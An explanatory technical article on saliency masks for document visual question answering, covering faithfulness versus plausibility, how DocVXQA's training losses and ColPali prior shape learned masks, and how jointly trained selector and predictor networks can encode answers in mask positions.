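# What learned saliency masks mark, and how annotated answer regions can check them

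## What a saliency mask shows, and the different things it can mean

Document question answering is the task of answering a written question from an image of a document page, such as an invoice, contract or form. Most current systems are vision-language models, which are neural networks that take an image and text as input and produce text. The model divides the page into small tiles called patches and converts each one into a list of numbers, which the rest of the network combines with the question. It then outputs a short string, such as a name or a sum of money, without showing where on the page the answer came from.

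A saliency mask is a map over an image that keeps or weights the regions presented as explaining the model's output. A mask with graded values is a heatmap, and applying a threshold to it splits the page into visible and hidden parts. The same kind of map can accompany answers to questions about photographs. But "explaining" can mean several things, and *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on what the maps are for.

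### Maps computed afterwards and masks learned with the model

Most saliency methods are post-hoc, meaning they compute a map from a finished model without changing its weights. An attention map shows how strongly the network mixes information from each image patch into its later computations. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that uses gradients, which measure how much an output score would change if an internal value changed slightly. The method averages the gradients over each of the network's last feature maps (grids of numbers that respond to visual patterns), adds up the maps weighted by these averages, and discards the negative values to produce a coarse heatmap. Occlusion greys out one cell of the image at a time and records how far the model's confidence in its answer falls, so it needs no access to the network's internals.

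*AnswerMap* (2026) sorts these methods by what a single cell's score measures. Attention and gradient maps measure how information travels through the network. Occlusion measures whether a cell is necessary when the rest of the image stays visible. The paper's own method shows the model one strip of the image at a time to measure whether that strip is enough on its own. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, deleting the eighth of the image that the strip method ranked highest changed 53% of previously correct answers, compared with 49% for occlusion and 19% for attention. Deleting random cells changed 8%.

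Calculation alone also cannot determine which map is the true one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that each input feature has an unknown importance score, but only one prediction constrains all the scores, so infinitely many maps fit.

A learned mask comes from a trained part of the model. Souibgui, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *DocVXQA*, trained a network to predict a mask over the page, hide everything outside it and answer from what remained. This ties the mask to the answer more closely than a map drawn afterwards, but it is still unclear what the mask marks. Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, built on the same idea and judged that the mask's role "remains ambiguous", since it may cover material broadly relevant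 to the question rather than the position of the answer. Building an explanation into the model also does not make it trustworthy. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs verification. Their example is attention, which some researchers accepted as an explanation by design until others cast doubt on it.

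### One invoice, five readings

An invented invoice illustrates the ambiguity. The page measures 1,000 by 1,000 units. The question is "What is the total amount?" and the correct answer is "$180,000", both taken from an example in Souibgui and colleagues' paper. The value occupies a box of 100 by 20 units, or 0.2% of the page. The row containing the label "Total amount" and the value measures 600 by 40 units, or 2.4% of the page. Near the top, a line about the customer's credit limit also shows $180,000, in a box of the same size as the first.

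Whatever a mask means, its patches mark these regions only coarsely. Indrehus and colleagues divide a page into 512 patches by default. On the invoice, square patches would measure about 44 by 44 units, so the value box would touch at least three of them. A mask that keeps those three covers nearly three times the area of the box.

Suppose a model answers by a crude rule. It compares all the sums of money on the page and copies the largest, or the one nearest the top if several tie. The model copied its answer from the credit-limit line, and the answer is correct. A mask for this answer could mark any of the following.

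| Reading of the mask | Region on the invoice | Area in square units |
|---|---|---|
| Where the answer is | The value in the total row | 2,000 |
| What is relevant to the question | The total row, and probably more | 24,000 or more |
| What suffices for the model's answer | Either copy of the figure, alone | 2,000 |
| What is necessary for the model's answer | Both copies of the figure together | 4,000 |
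| What the model used | All the sums, with the credit-limit figure as the one copied | Depends on the number of sums |

The location of the answer is a fact about the page and doesn't depend on the model. Relevance also depends only on the page and the question, but it has no clear boundary. The label is surely relevant, and the column heading, the subtotal and the tax line are relevant to some degree, so someone has to decide where to stop.

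Sufficiency and necessity concern the model, and an experimenter can test both by hiding parts of the image. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define a sufficient explanation as a minimal set of pixels that preserves the classifier's output when everything else is masked. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose masking changes the output while everything else stays visible. On the invoice, each copy of the figure is sufficient on its own. Photographs also commonly have several sufficient regions. For a single image, *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) collects as many minimal sets of regions as a search can find, each of which preserves at least 90% of the classifier's score. Neither copy of the figure on the invoice is necessary by itself, because the model gives the same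 answer when only one is hidden. *AnswerMap* describes necessity as a signal that redundancy hides. Occluding one small cell at a time would give both copies a score near zero, although the answer can come only from those copies.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) states graded versions of the two conditions. Let f(all) be the model's output for the full image. Let f(S) be its average output when only region S keeps its original content, f(rest) its average output when everything except S does, and f(none) its average output when nothing does. For a small tolerance ε,

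- S is sufficient if |f(S) − f(all)| ≤ ε;
- S is necessary if |f(rest) − f(none)| ≤ ε.

This necessity condition is stricter than Kelly and Chockler's. Removing S must bring the output down to what the model would produce with no content, whereas theirs requires only that the top label change.

The same paper applied the definitions to a classifier that detects haemorrhages in brain scans. The sufficient masks marked one or two of the haemorrhages in a scan and never all of them, while the necessary masks covered at least part of every one. When a scan contains several haemorrhages, each is enough for a positive result, and removing any single one doesn't change that result. A radiologist who saw only the sufficient mask could easily conclude that the model had missed the others.

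A set of pixels that is sufficient alone can also stop being sufficient when more pixels are added. Kelly and Chockler found a set that was enough for a classifier to output "ladybug", but when they added at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph, the output changed to a young newt. With the whole photograph, the output is "ladybug" again. So a region that is enough on its own may not have the same role when the model processes the full image.

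What the model used is the hardest of the five to establish. On the invoice, the model copied its answer from the credit-limit line, which does not overlap the total row, and the label "Total amount" played no role. Neither kind of hiding test singles out the credit-limit line, because either copy of the figure passes the sufficiency test and the necessity test returns the two as a pair.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

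Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. A visual mask is plausible if it agrees with what a person would mark. An explanation can have either property without the other. For the crude model's answer, a mask over the total row would be plausible but unfaithful. A mask over the credit-limit line would be close to faithful, but most readers would think it was a mistake.

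An annotated region, such as a box someone has drawn around the value or the row, can test plausibility directly. The annotator looks at the page and the question and needs no access to the model, so a mask that agrees with the box agrees with a human judgement about the page. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that studies of text models often quantify plausibility by resemblance to highlights that people have marked. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also classes the Pointing Game, a common check of saliency maps against annotated objects, as a measure of plausibility. Overlap scores for document masks measure plausibility too.

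Jacovi and Goldberg go further and rule human labels out of any evaluation of faithfulness, because a good method should explain wrong outputs as well as right ones, and a human label records what the model should have done. If a model answers the invoice question with the subtotal, a faithful mask would mark the subtotal and score zero against a box around the total. The score would correctly reflect the wrong answer, but it would make a faithful explanation look bad. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* even argues that implausible explanations are the really useful ones, which seems right for finding faults in a model, provided the explanation is faithful.

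Faithfulness has no equally direct test, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning and compare the mask with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as an open validation problem, in which researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions and reach conclusions that can vary across tasks and models. Tests that hide parts of the input to check sufficiency and necessity are such proxies.

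A saliency map can also agree with an annotation for reasons that have little to do with the model. *Feature salience* (2026) reports a controlled study in which researchers trained image classifiers under conditions that made a given feature informative for some models and not for others. The maps from common attribution methods barely changed between conditions, and most of them closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector. The total on an invoice is often printed in bold type inside a ruled box, so a map that only followed strong edges could mark the right row and score well against the annotation, whatever the model had learned.

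### What a person checking an answer needs

Suppose a clerk who has to approve the invoice sees the answer "$180,000" with a mask. If the mask keeps the whole total row, the clerk can read the label and value together and confirm the answer. The mask doesn't have to be faithful here, because the clerk is checking the page, not the model. A mask that keeps only the value box is less useful, because it shows only that "$180,000" appears on the page, which would be equally true of the credit limit.

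A plausible mask becomes a problem when the clerk takes it as evidence of how the model works and stops checking. On the next invoice, the total is $95,000 and the credit limit is still $180,000, but the crude model answers "$180,000" again. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *CiteVQA* that real document models can also reach the correct answer while grounding it in the wrong passage, which is a serious risk in law, finance and medicine.

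How concentrated an attention map looks is a poor guide to whether the model's answer is right. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models and found a correlation of 0.001 between concentrated attention and correct answers across 3,090 examples. The models still relied on the patches they attended to, since masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points.

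Some masks help people check a model's answers. In a study by Indrehus and colleagues, 17 participants tried to answer questions from the model's visual explanations alone. They recovered the correct answer 88% of the time when the model had been right and 15% of the time when it had been wrong, so failing to find the answer in the marked region was a useful warning that the model might be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg explain why this usefulness is not evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its output is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system even though all its explanations would be false.

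A mask can also reveal too much. *Selective Disclosure*, a 2026 paper on document question answering, finds that coarse visual explanations can expose sensitive text even when the system restricts the written answer. On the invoice, a large mask around the total might include a bank account number on the next line. The paper addresses this by locating restricted lines and covering them according to the viewer's role.

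A related experiment on images sent to cloud models suggests that choosing the region by relevance does not solve the problem. *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (2026) used 99 pairs of questions. Each pair concerned the same sensitive item, but only one of the two questions required it. Cropping to the target of the question kept the item recoverable in 94% of the cases that required it, but concealed it in only 34% of the others. A method that estimated what each question needed raised these rates to 97% and 72%.

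## How the training objective decides what a learned mask marks

A network that produces masks is trained to lower a loss, so its masks come to mark whatever lowers that loss. DocVXQA, a document question answering system by Souibgui and colleagues, has a loss with three main terms. These terms favour different regions of the page, and the balance between them determines what the mask shows.

### From the page to the mask to the answer

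DocVXQA extends Pix2Struct, a document model that reads text from pixels without separate text-recognition software. Pix2Struct learned to do this by converting partly hidden screenshots of web pages into simplified HTML. Its encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and its decoder uses those lists to write the answer. The question is printed on the image as text. Souibgui and colleagues used the base version, which has 282 million parameters, and first fine-tuned it on DocVQA, a dataset of questions about scanned industry documents.

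The system then processes every page twice:

1. Pix2Struct processes the full page together with the question.
2. A small added network, the mask head, takes the encoder's numbers for each patch, the decoder's attention to it and its position. From these it computes a relevance score between 0 and 1.
3. The system multiplies the page by these scores, which hides the patches that scored near 0.
4. Pix2Struct processes the masked page with the same question and outputs the answer.

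Training changes the encoder, the mask head and the output layer for text, and leaves the decoder as it was.

The model produces the mask in a first pass over the whole page, then produces the final answer from the masked page. The two passes can lead to different answers. In one published example, the correct delivery point on a form is "phipps bend", but the full system answered "miops Reid" from the complete page and "shipping pound" from the masked one. At most, the mask explains the second answer. It explains what the model does with an unmasked page only if the model works the same way in both cases.

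### Deriving the loss

The design starts from the information bottleneck, a framework for compressing data while keeping the part that helps to predict something else. Let X be the page, M the mask, X⊙M the masked page and Y the correct answer. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The best mask is the one that minimises

β · I(X; X⊙M) − I(X⊙M; Y).

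The first term measures how much of the page survives the masking, and minimality means keeping it small. The second term measures how much information the masked page gives about the answer, and sufficiency means keeping it large. The number β sets the penalty for keeping content.

In *DIB-X*, Choi, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already trained image models on these two principles and a third, interactivity, which brings in knowledge from outside the model. They supplied that knowledge as "prior explanations" from the relevant field and tested the method on handwritten digits and two sets of marine monitoring data. DocVXQA keeps all three principles but enforces minimality and interactivity in new ways.

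Sufficiency is the easiest to turn into a training objective. The second term equals H(Y) − H(Y | X⊙M), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the page and H(Y | X⊙M) is the uncertainty left after seeing the masked page. The dataset fixes H(Y), so training only has to reduce H(Y | X⊙M). It does this by minimising a stand-in, the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The loss on an example is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1.

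Y is the annotated answer here, whereas the definitions of sufficiency in the previous section use the model's own output on the full image. If a model reads an invoice and wrongly answers with the subtotal, the cross-entropy is still lower for a mask that leads it to the total. Training therefore favours regions from which the model could answer correctly, whether or not it would use them without the mask.

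For minimality, which proved harder, Souibgui and colleagues first tried to calculate I(X; X⊙M) with the kind of entropy measure that DIB-X uses. This did not work as they had hoped, possibly because the measure is sensitive to its settings on large images. They replaced it with two simpler penalties. The L1 penalty adds up the mask values, so the mask is penalised for every patch it keeps. The continuity penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring patches, which discourages scattered specks.

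Replacing the original formula with an L1 penalty changes what "minimal" means. A blank margin contains almost no information, so the original formula would barely penalize keeping it, but the L1 penalty is as large for the margin as for a paragraph of the same size.

The training losses are easy to calculate for the previous section's invented invoice, whose page measures 1,000 by 1,000 units. Indrehus and colleagues list DocVXQA as using 1,024 patches, which would make a 32 by 32 grid on this page. Suppose that the mask contains only 0s and 1s, that the label "Total amount" is as large as the value "$180,000", and that everything lines up with the grid as closely as possible.

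| What the mask keeps | L1 penalty | Continuity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The value only | 4 | 10 |
| The label and the value, as two separate pieces | 8 | 20 |
| The whole total row | 40 | 44 |
| The whole page | 1,024 | 0 |

Among the masks that leave the correct value legible, the one that keeps only that value has the lowest training loss. If the model copies "$180,000" equally well with and without the label beside it, neither sufficiency nor minimality favours including the label. When Souibgui and colleagues trained with these terms alone, the mask often shrank to the answer itself, which they considered useless as an explanation.

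Their remedy was the third term. ColPali, a separate model that matches questions to pages, produces a heatmap P for the same page and question, and the loss penalises the mean squared difference between P and the learned mask. The full objective is

γ · MSE(P, M) + β · (L1 and continuity penalties) + cross-entropy.

A short calculation shows how these terms combine. Take a single patch with mask value m, and ignore the continuity penalty. Let p now be ColPali's score for the patch, and let g be the rate at which the cross-entropy falls as m increases. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

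m = p + (g − β) / 2γ,

cut off at 0 and 1. The patch starts from ColPali's score, gains if revealing it helps the model to answer, and loses a fixed amount for the space it takes up. The published settings are β = 5 and γ = 0.5, but these numbers alone don't show which term dominates, because the balance also depends on how the code averages each term over the page. The mask head also shares its weights across all pages, so it can't solve this equation separately for each patch. The formula describes the direction in which the training pulls.

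Where revealing a patch makes no difference to the answer, g is zero and the mask there is a trimmed copy of ColPali's heatmap. On the invoice, the label could survive because ColPali scores it highly, and the value because the model needs it to answer. The mask would then mark some patches because they affect the answer and others because they resemble the question, so it would have no single meaning as a whole.

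The credit-limit line is a harder case. If the model can read both copies of the figure equally well, revealing either one lowers the cross-entropy, so only the prior can favour the right one.

### What ColPali contributes

ColPali's developers trained it for retrieval, the task of finding the right page in a large collection. *ColPali* (2024) describes how the model represents each patch of a page, and each token of the question (a word or part of a word), as a list of 128 numbers. It scores a page by late interaction:

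page score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ),

where qᵢ is the list for question token i, dⱼ is the list for patch j, and the dot product is large when the two are similar. Each token finds its best match anywhere on the page, and the model adds up these matches.

The training set contained 118,695 question-page pairs. For each question, the loss pushed the correct page's score above that of the highest-scoring wrong page in the same batch. The loss used only these page scores, so it did not correct the model for matching a token in the wrong place as long as the correct page scored highest.

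The heatmap is a by-product of the same similarities. *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (Georgiou, 2025) gives each patch its highest similarity to any token of the question, and Indrehus and colleagues do the same. A patch can therefore score highly because it resembles one word of the question, even if it is unrelated to the rest.

Examples suggest that these heatmaps mostly follow the wording of the question. In *ColPali*, the token "hour" matched "hourly" and "hours" on a chart, and also the axis showing the hours of the day. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction* (2025) examines a question about the services a health team provides. "Services" matched a patch containing "service", while "health" and "team" matched the patches directly above those words. "Provide" matched a fragment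 of another word and a piece of white background.

For "What is the total amount?", a prior of this kind should mark the words "Total amount", and perhaps "Subtotal" and the heading of an "Amount" column. It is much less likely to mark "$180,000", which shares no words with the question. This is close to what Souibgui and colleagues needed, because their other terms already favoured the answer and the prior adds the label. But the result depends on how the question is worded. If it were "How much does the customer owe?", fewer words in the same row would match.

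Measurements of how well such heatmaps locate answers vary widely. Indrehus and colleagues compared heatmaps from two models of the ColPali type with boxes around the answers in DocVQA. The highest-scoring 30% of the heatmap contained on average 29% of the answer region for ColQwen2.5, about as much as a random 30% of the page would, and 41% for ColSmol-500M. After the researchers suppressed blank areas and page borders, these figures rose to 74% and 77%. Precision, the share of the selected area that belongs to the answer, rose by a smaller factor, so the selected area had probably grown.

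Georgiou's results look much better. With a newer model, ColQwen3-4B, 59.7% of the regions chosen had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated evidence, compared with about 6.7% for regions chosen at random. (IoU is the area where two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover.) But text-recognition software had already divided each page into about 15 regions, and the heatmap was used only to rank them. Picking the right region from a list is easier than outlining it, and DocVXQA's loss uses the prior as a target for each patch.

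Souibgui and colleagues acknowledge that ColPali's heatmaps often disagree with human intuition, and they present the learned mask as a refinement. Even so, where Choi and colleagues had used the prior in DIB-X to supply domain knowledge, DocVXQA uses it to supply another model's estimate of similarity, which no one has checked page by page.

### How each term moves the mask

Souibgui and colleagues trained the system on DocVQA with one, two and all three terms. The pixel ratio is the share of the page that the mask keeps. ANLS scores text answers from 0 to 1 and tolerates small spelling errors.

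| Terms in the loss | Accuracy | ANLS | Pixel ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.51 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Sufficiency and minimality | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Sufficiency, minimality and ColPali prior | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

With sufficiency alone, the mask keeps the whole page because hiding a patch can never earn a reward. Adding minimality makes the mask hide 98% of the page and cuts accuracy by more than half. Adding the prior brings back about a fifth of the page and half of the accuracy.

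The paper interprets the middle row as overfitting, in which the mask fits the answer so tightly that it discards context the model needs on new documents. Overfitting may explain the drop to 0.19, but the mask might instead miss the answer on unfamiliar pages, or Pix2Struct might be bad at reading a few words on an otherwise empty page. Indrehus and colleagues have evidence for the last explanation. They fine-tuned a Pix2Struct model on pages with everything hidden except the correct answer boxes, and it reached an accuracy of only 0.28. When they enlarged the same boxes to fill the image, accuracy rose to 0.78. The enlarged boxes contained no more context than the masked pages, so much of the loss must have come from the way the answer was presented.

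The mask in the last row has ColPali's guidance, but it also shows more than eleven times as much of the page as the mask in the row above, so some of the gain might have come from the extra area alone. A lower β without any prior would presumably have produced larger masks too. Testing this would require masks of equal size with and without the prior, which the ablation doesn't include.

### Comparison with other explanation methods

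The comparison with existing methods offers a partial substitute, because it includes ColPali's heatmap on its own. Among the other methods, raw attention comes from the model's last layer, while attention rollout combines all layers. For each method, Souibgui and colleagues produced a heatmap, cleaned it up, applied a threshold and gave the masked page to their fine-tuned Pix2Struct. They used DocVQA and PFL-DocVQA, which is about six times as large and came out of privacy research.

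| Method and threshold | DocVQA accuracy | DocVQA pixel ratio | PFL-DocVQA accuracy | PFL-DocVQA pixel ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pix2Struct, full page | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| DocVXQA, full page | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Raw attention, 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Raw attention, 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Raw attention, 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
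| Attention rollout, 0.00001 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM, 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| ColPali heatmap, 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| DocVXQA, 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| DocVXQA, 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

DocVXQA clearly beats attention and Grad-CAM. On DocVQA, its mask at the higher threshold keeps 11% of the page and gives an accuracy of 0.30, whereas raw attention keeps 20% and gives 0.20. Attention rollout looks worst partly because its masks are small. When it keeps 7% of the page, it does about as well as raw attention does when keeping 8%.

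DocVXQA's advantage over ColPali is less clear. On DocVQA, the two masks keep the same share of the page and give the same accuracy, though DocVXQA has a slightly higher ANLS (0.54 against 0.50). Training the mask therefore added little to the prior there, although ColPali had some help because its heatmap came from both the question and the answer. On PFL-DocVQA, DocVXQA does much better, and even its smaller mask beats ColPali's larger one.

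Learning to explain also made the model worse at answering. The authors call the decrease on full pages slight, which is fair for DocVQA, where accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.51, but not for PFL-DocVQA, where it fell from 0.80 to 0.57. They suggest that accuracy fell because the model had to learn to handle masked and unmasked pages at the same time.

### What people thought of the masks

In the first of two human studies, 42 participants rated masks of 10 documents. For each document, they saw the question, the correct answer and masks from ColPali, DocVXQA and two settings of raw attention. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they would be in answering from the masked image alone. DocVXQA averaged 4.49, ColPali 3.97 and the better attention mask 2.90. They also rated whether the image contained only the necessary information, presented clearly enough to explain the model's reasoning. On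 this rating, DocVXQA averaged 3.56, ColPali 3.02 and the better attention mask 2.75.

The participants already knew the correct answer when they rated their confidence. Someone who knows that the answer is "$180,000" can find it in a masked invoice and feel sure, even if the mask has hidden the label that someone else would need to identify it. Indrehus and colleagues avoided this problem in the study described earlier by having people work out the answer from the explanation. For the second rating, the participants could judge only plausibility, because they had no access to the model's reasoning and so could not detect an unfaithful mask.

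The second study compared DocVXQA directly with ColPali. Twelve participants each judged 21 question-answer pairs and preferred DocVXQA's mask in 163 of the 252 trials, or 64.7%. All 12 favoured it overall. The reported 95% confidence interval is 58.4% to 70.6%, about the width expected from 252 independent trials. These trials weren't independent because they involved only 12 people and 21 pairs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The results also don't show why people preferred DocVXQA's masks, which may have contained the right evidence or just looked tidier.

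### Context or location

Souibgui and colleagues added the prior because they thought a mask covering only the answer was "a mere visual reproduction of the textual answer". On this view, an explanation has to show the surrounding material that makes the answer right. Indrehus and colleagues call the mask's role ambiguous and object that it mixes relevance to the question with the location of the answer. Their system, CoExVQA, predicts the two separately.

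The disagreement arises partly because some of the same researchers revised their earlier work. Changkyu Choi co-wrote DIB-X, DocVXQA and the 2026 paper. CoExVQA still learns its relevance heatmap from a ColPali-type prior.

Indrehus and colleagues base their criticism of DocVXQA on its design, without showing that its masks fail to locate answers. Their results table leaves DocVXQA's localisation scores blank because, they say, it provides no explicit answer location. But DocVXQA already draws boxes around the regions it keeps, so they could have measured how much of each answer box its masks contain. The criticism is still reasonable, because nothing in the loss separates patches that contain the answer from patches that resemble the question. How often this misleads a reader is unknown.

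An overlap score would not have shown whether the mask marks the answer. A mask that keeps 23% of the invoice can contain the whole value box, which covers 0.2% of the page, and still have an IoU below 0.01 because the mask is designed to include context.

The case against answer-only masks is also weaker when the reader can see the rest of the page. If the system hides everything outside the mask, a lone "$180,000" only repeats the answer. But if it outlines the figure on the full page, the reader can see whether it is in the total row or on the credit-limit line, so the mask doesn't have to include that context.

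### When any number will do

Souibgui and colleagues illustrate their comparison with the question about the total amount. Every method except Grad-CAM produced a mask from which the model correctly answered "$180,000". They warn that a correct answer doesn't make the mask good, because a model that sees only one number will tend to give that number, even with no evidence that it is the total.

This is a problem for any test that hides part of the page and checks whether the answer is still right. Finding the total on a full invoice means choosing among several sums of money. If the mask leaves only one of them visible, the model no longer has to choose and can just read the number out. A correct answer then shows only that the right text was legible, not that the visible region contained a reason for choosing it. The usual answer scores can't detect the difference either. *Where is this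 coming from?* (Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) criticises common measures for document question answering because they ignore whether an answer is grounded in the page at all.

DocVXQA's training has the same weakness. Its cross-entropy term in effect repeats this test on every training page, so it can't train the mask to include a label that the model can answer without. DocVXQA had to get that context from ColPali instead.

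The paper's warning comes from a single example, and the low accuracy of the 2% masks suggests that isolated answers often fail for other reasons, such as poor legibility. To measure how common the problem is, an experimenter could leave a different number visible, such as the tax, and ask for the total again. If the model answered with the tax, its earlier success with "$180,000" would be very weak evidence of the mask's quality.

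## How a mask can pass on the answer without marking the evidence

When researchers train the network that draws the mask together with the network that answers, the choice of region can itself encode the answer. The second network can then answer correctly even if the visible part of the page contains only some of the evidence, or none. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) called this encoding the prediction in the explanation and showed how joint training rewards it.

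### Two networks with one objective

The methods they studied have two parts. A selector looks at the whole input and chooses which features to keep, where a feature may be a pixel, a group of pixels or an entry in a patient's record. A predictor receives only those features and outputs a label. Joint training adjusts both networks to maximise

E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ · R(s) ].

Here x is the input, y is the correct label, s is the selector's mask, and m(x, s) is the input with everything outside the mask hidden. q is the probability the predictor gives the correct label. The penalty R grows with the number of features kept, and λ sets its weight. E is the average over the training data and the selector's choices. The two terms play the same roles as sufficiency and minimality in DocVXQA's loss. INVASE (2019) uses this objective directly, while L2X (2018) fixes the number of features in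 advance instead of penalising it.

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and let it keep only one of each image's 784 pixels. It still classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the whole image. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had classified the digit itself and selected a pixel whose position encoded the answer, and the predictor had learned which positions stood for which digits.

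Their first lemma shows why one pixel is enough. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty rises with every feature kept, then the best solution to the joint objective keeps at most one feature. The proof is a counting argument. With 784 pixels and ten digits, each digit can have its own pixel, so the predictor can identify the class from which pixel is kept, and keeping a second one would only add to the penalty.

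A further lemma extends the argument to uncertain predictions, with each mask representing a different set of probabilities. The number of masks that can serve as codes grows quickly with mask size. On a page of 1,024 patches, there are 524,801 ways to keep two patches or fewer. In principle, these masks could represent every whole-dollar amount from $0 to $524,800, including the invoice's $180,000, even if all the visible patches were blank.

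The problem can also occur in text. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that training a selector and predictor together can create spurious correlations even in a clean dataset. For example, a comma has nothing to do with whether a review is positive, but it predicts the label perfectly if the selector keeps commas only in positive reviews.

### The missing header

Encoding can also happen when the mask marks something relevant. Suppose a question asks for the gross total on an invoice whose table has "Net" and "Gross" columns, and suppliers differ in which column they put first. A selector can find the "Gross" heading and keep only the cell at the bottom of that column, and the predictor can then copy the number. The heading determined which cell to keep, but the mask doesn't include the heading.

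Jethani and colleagues call this kind of input a control-flow feature. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. For a patient with chest pain, heart imaging is informative about the risk of death when troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful when troponin is normal. A mask that shows only the chosen image leaves out the troponin result that determined the choice.

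Their second lemma concerns labels produced by a decision tree in which each branch ends in a different set of features. The best solution to the joint objective leaves out any feature that only decides which branch to follow. To prove this, they compare a selector that keeps every feature along the path with one that keeps only the features at its end. Because these final sets differ, the predictor can infer the branch from the mask, and both selectors allow equally good predictions. The smaller mask has the lower penalty, so joint training favours it.

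In documents, a mask can leave out the header even more easily than in the lemma, because a model that sees only one number tends to copy it without having to learn which branch the mask stands for.

### An evaluator that cannot learn the code

Masks can be checked by giving the masked inputs to another model, but the result depends on how that model was trained. A model trained only on complete images may fail on masked ones just because they look unfamiliar. ROAR, an earlier evaluation method, avoids this by training a new model on the masked images. That model can then learn the selector's code, and *Don't be fooled* (2023) notes that ROAR may give good scores to explanations that hide the label in the locations of the removed features.

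Jethani and colleagues propose an evaluator, EVAL-X, that trains on random masks. For each training image, a separate coin flip determines whether to keep each feature, so the mask is unrelated to the label and there is no code to learn. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the evaluator learns the true probability of each label given the contents of any subset of features. The researchers then apply it to the selector's masks.

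REAL-X builds the same idea into the explanation method. Its predictor trains on random masks, and its selector learns to choose features from which that predictor does well. The predictor can't learn a code from the selector's choices because it never trains on them. The REAL-X paper also tests BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation procedure but trains the two networks jointly, to check that any improvement came from the change in training.

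Coin flips have a practical drawback that the proof of optimality does not cover. With 784 pixels, a random mask keeps about 392 and very rarely fewer than 350, so the evaluator is trained on almost no masks that keep only a few pixels. In a test by Jethani and colleagues, EVAL-X gave only slightly lower scores than separate models for every possible subset, but the test used 11 features, which have just 2,048 subsets.

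### Digits, synthetic data and chest X-rays

For MNIST, the researchers chose the sparsest setting of each method that kept its accuracy within 5% of the full-image model's.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to chance. The evaluator's lack of training on tiny masks hardly affects this result, since no single pixel can identify a digit reliably. BASE-X also showed signs of a code, marking some 1s and 7s with very few pixels or none. INVASE is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues observe that it kept much the same set of pixels for every digit, and a mask that never changes can't carry a code. Some of INVASE's drop in accuracy may therefore occur because EVAL-X is less accurate on unfamiliar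 masks.

The synthetic experiments tested whether the methods omit control-flow features. Each example consisted of 11 random numbers. The last number determined which of two formulas set the probability of the label, and each formula used a different group of the other ten. REAL-X selected this control-flow feature every time on all three datasets. The jointly trained methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time, although the lemma predicts that they never would. The paper attributes this to incomplete optimisation and, for L2X, to room for an extra feature.

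EVAL-X scores barely reflected the difference. On one dataset, INVASE selected the switch only 38% of the time but scored 0.868, compared with 0.873 for REAL-X, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, which made up as much as 10.7% of its selections, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

The chest X-ray experiment used 5,600 images, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. A model given the whole image was right 78.0% of the time. L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

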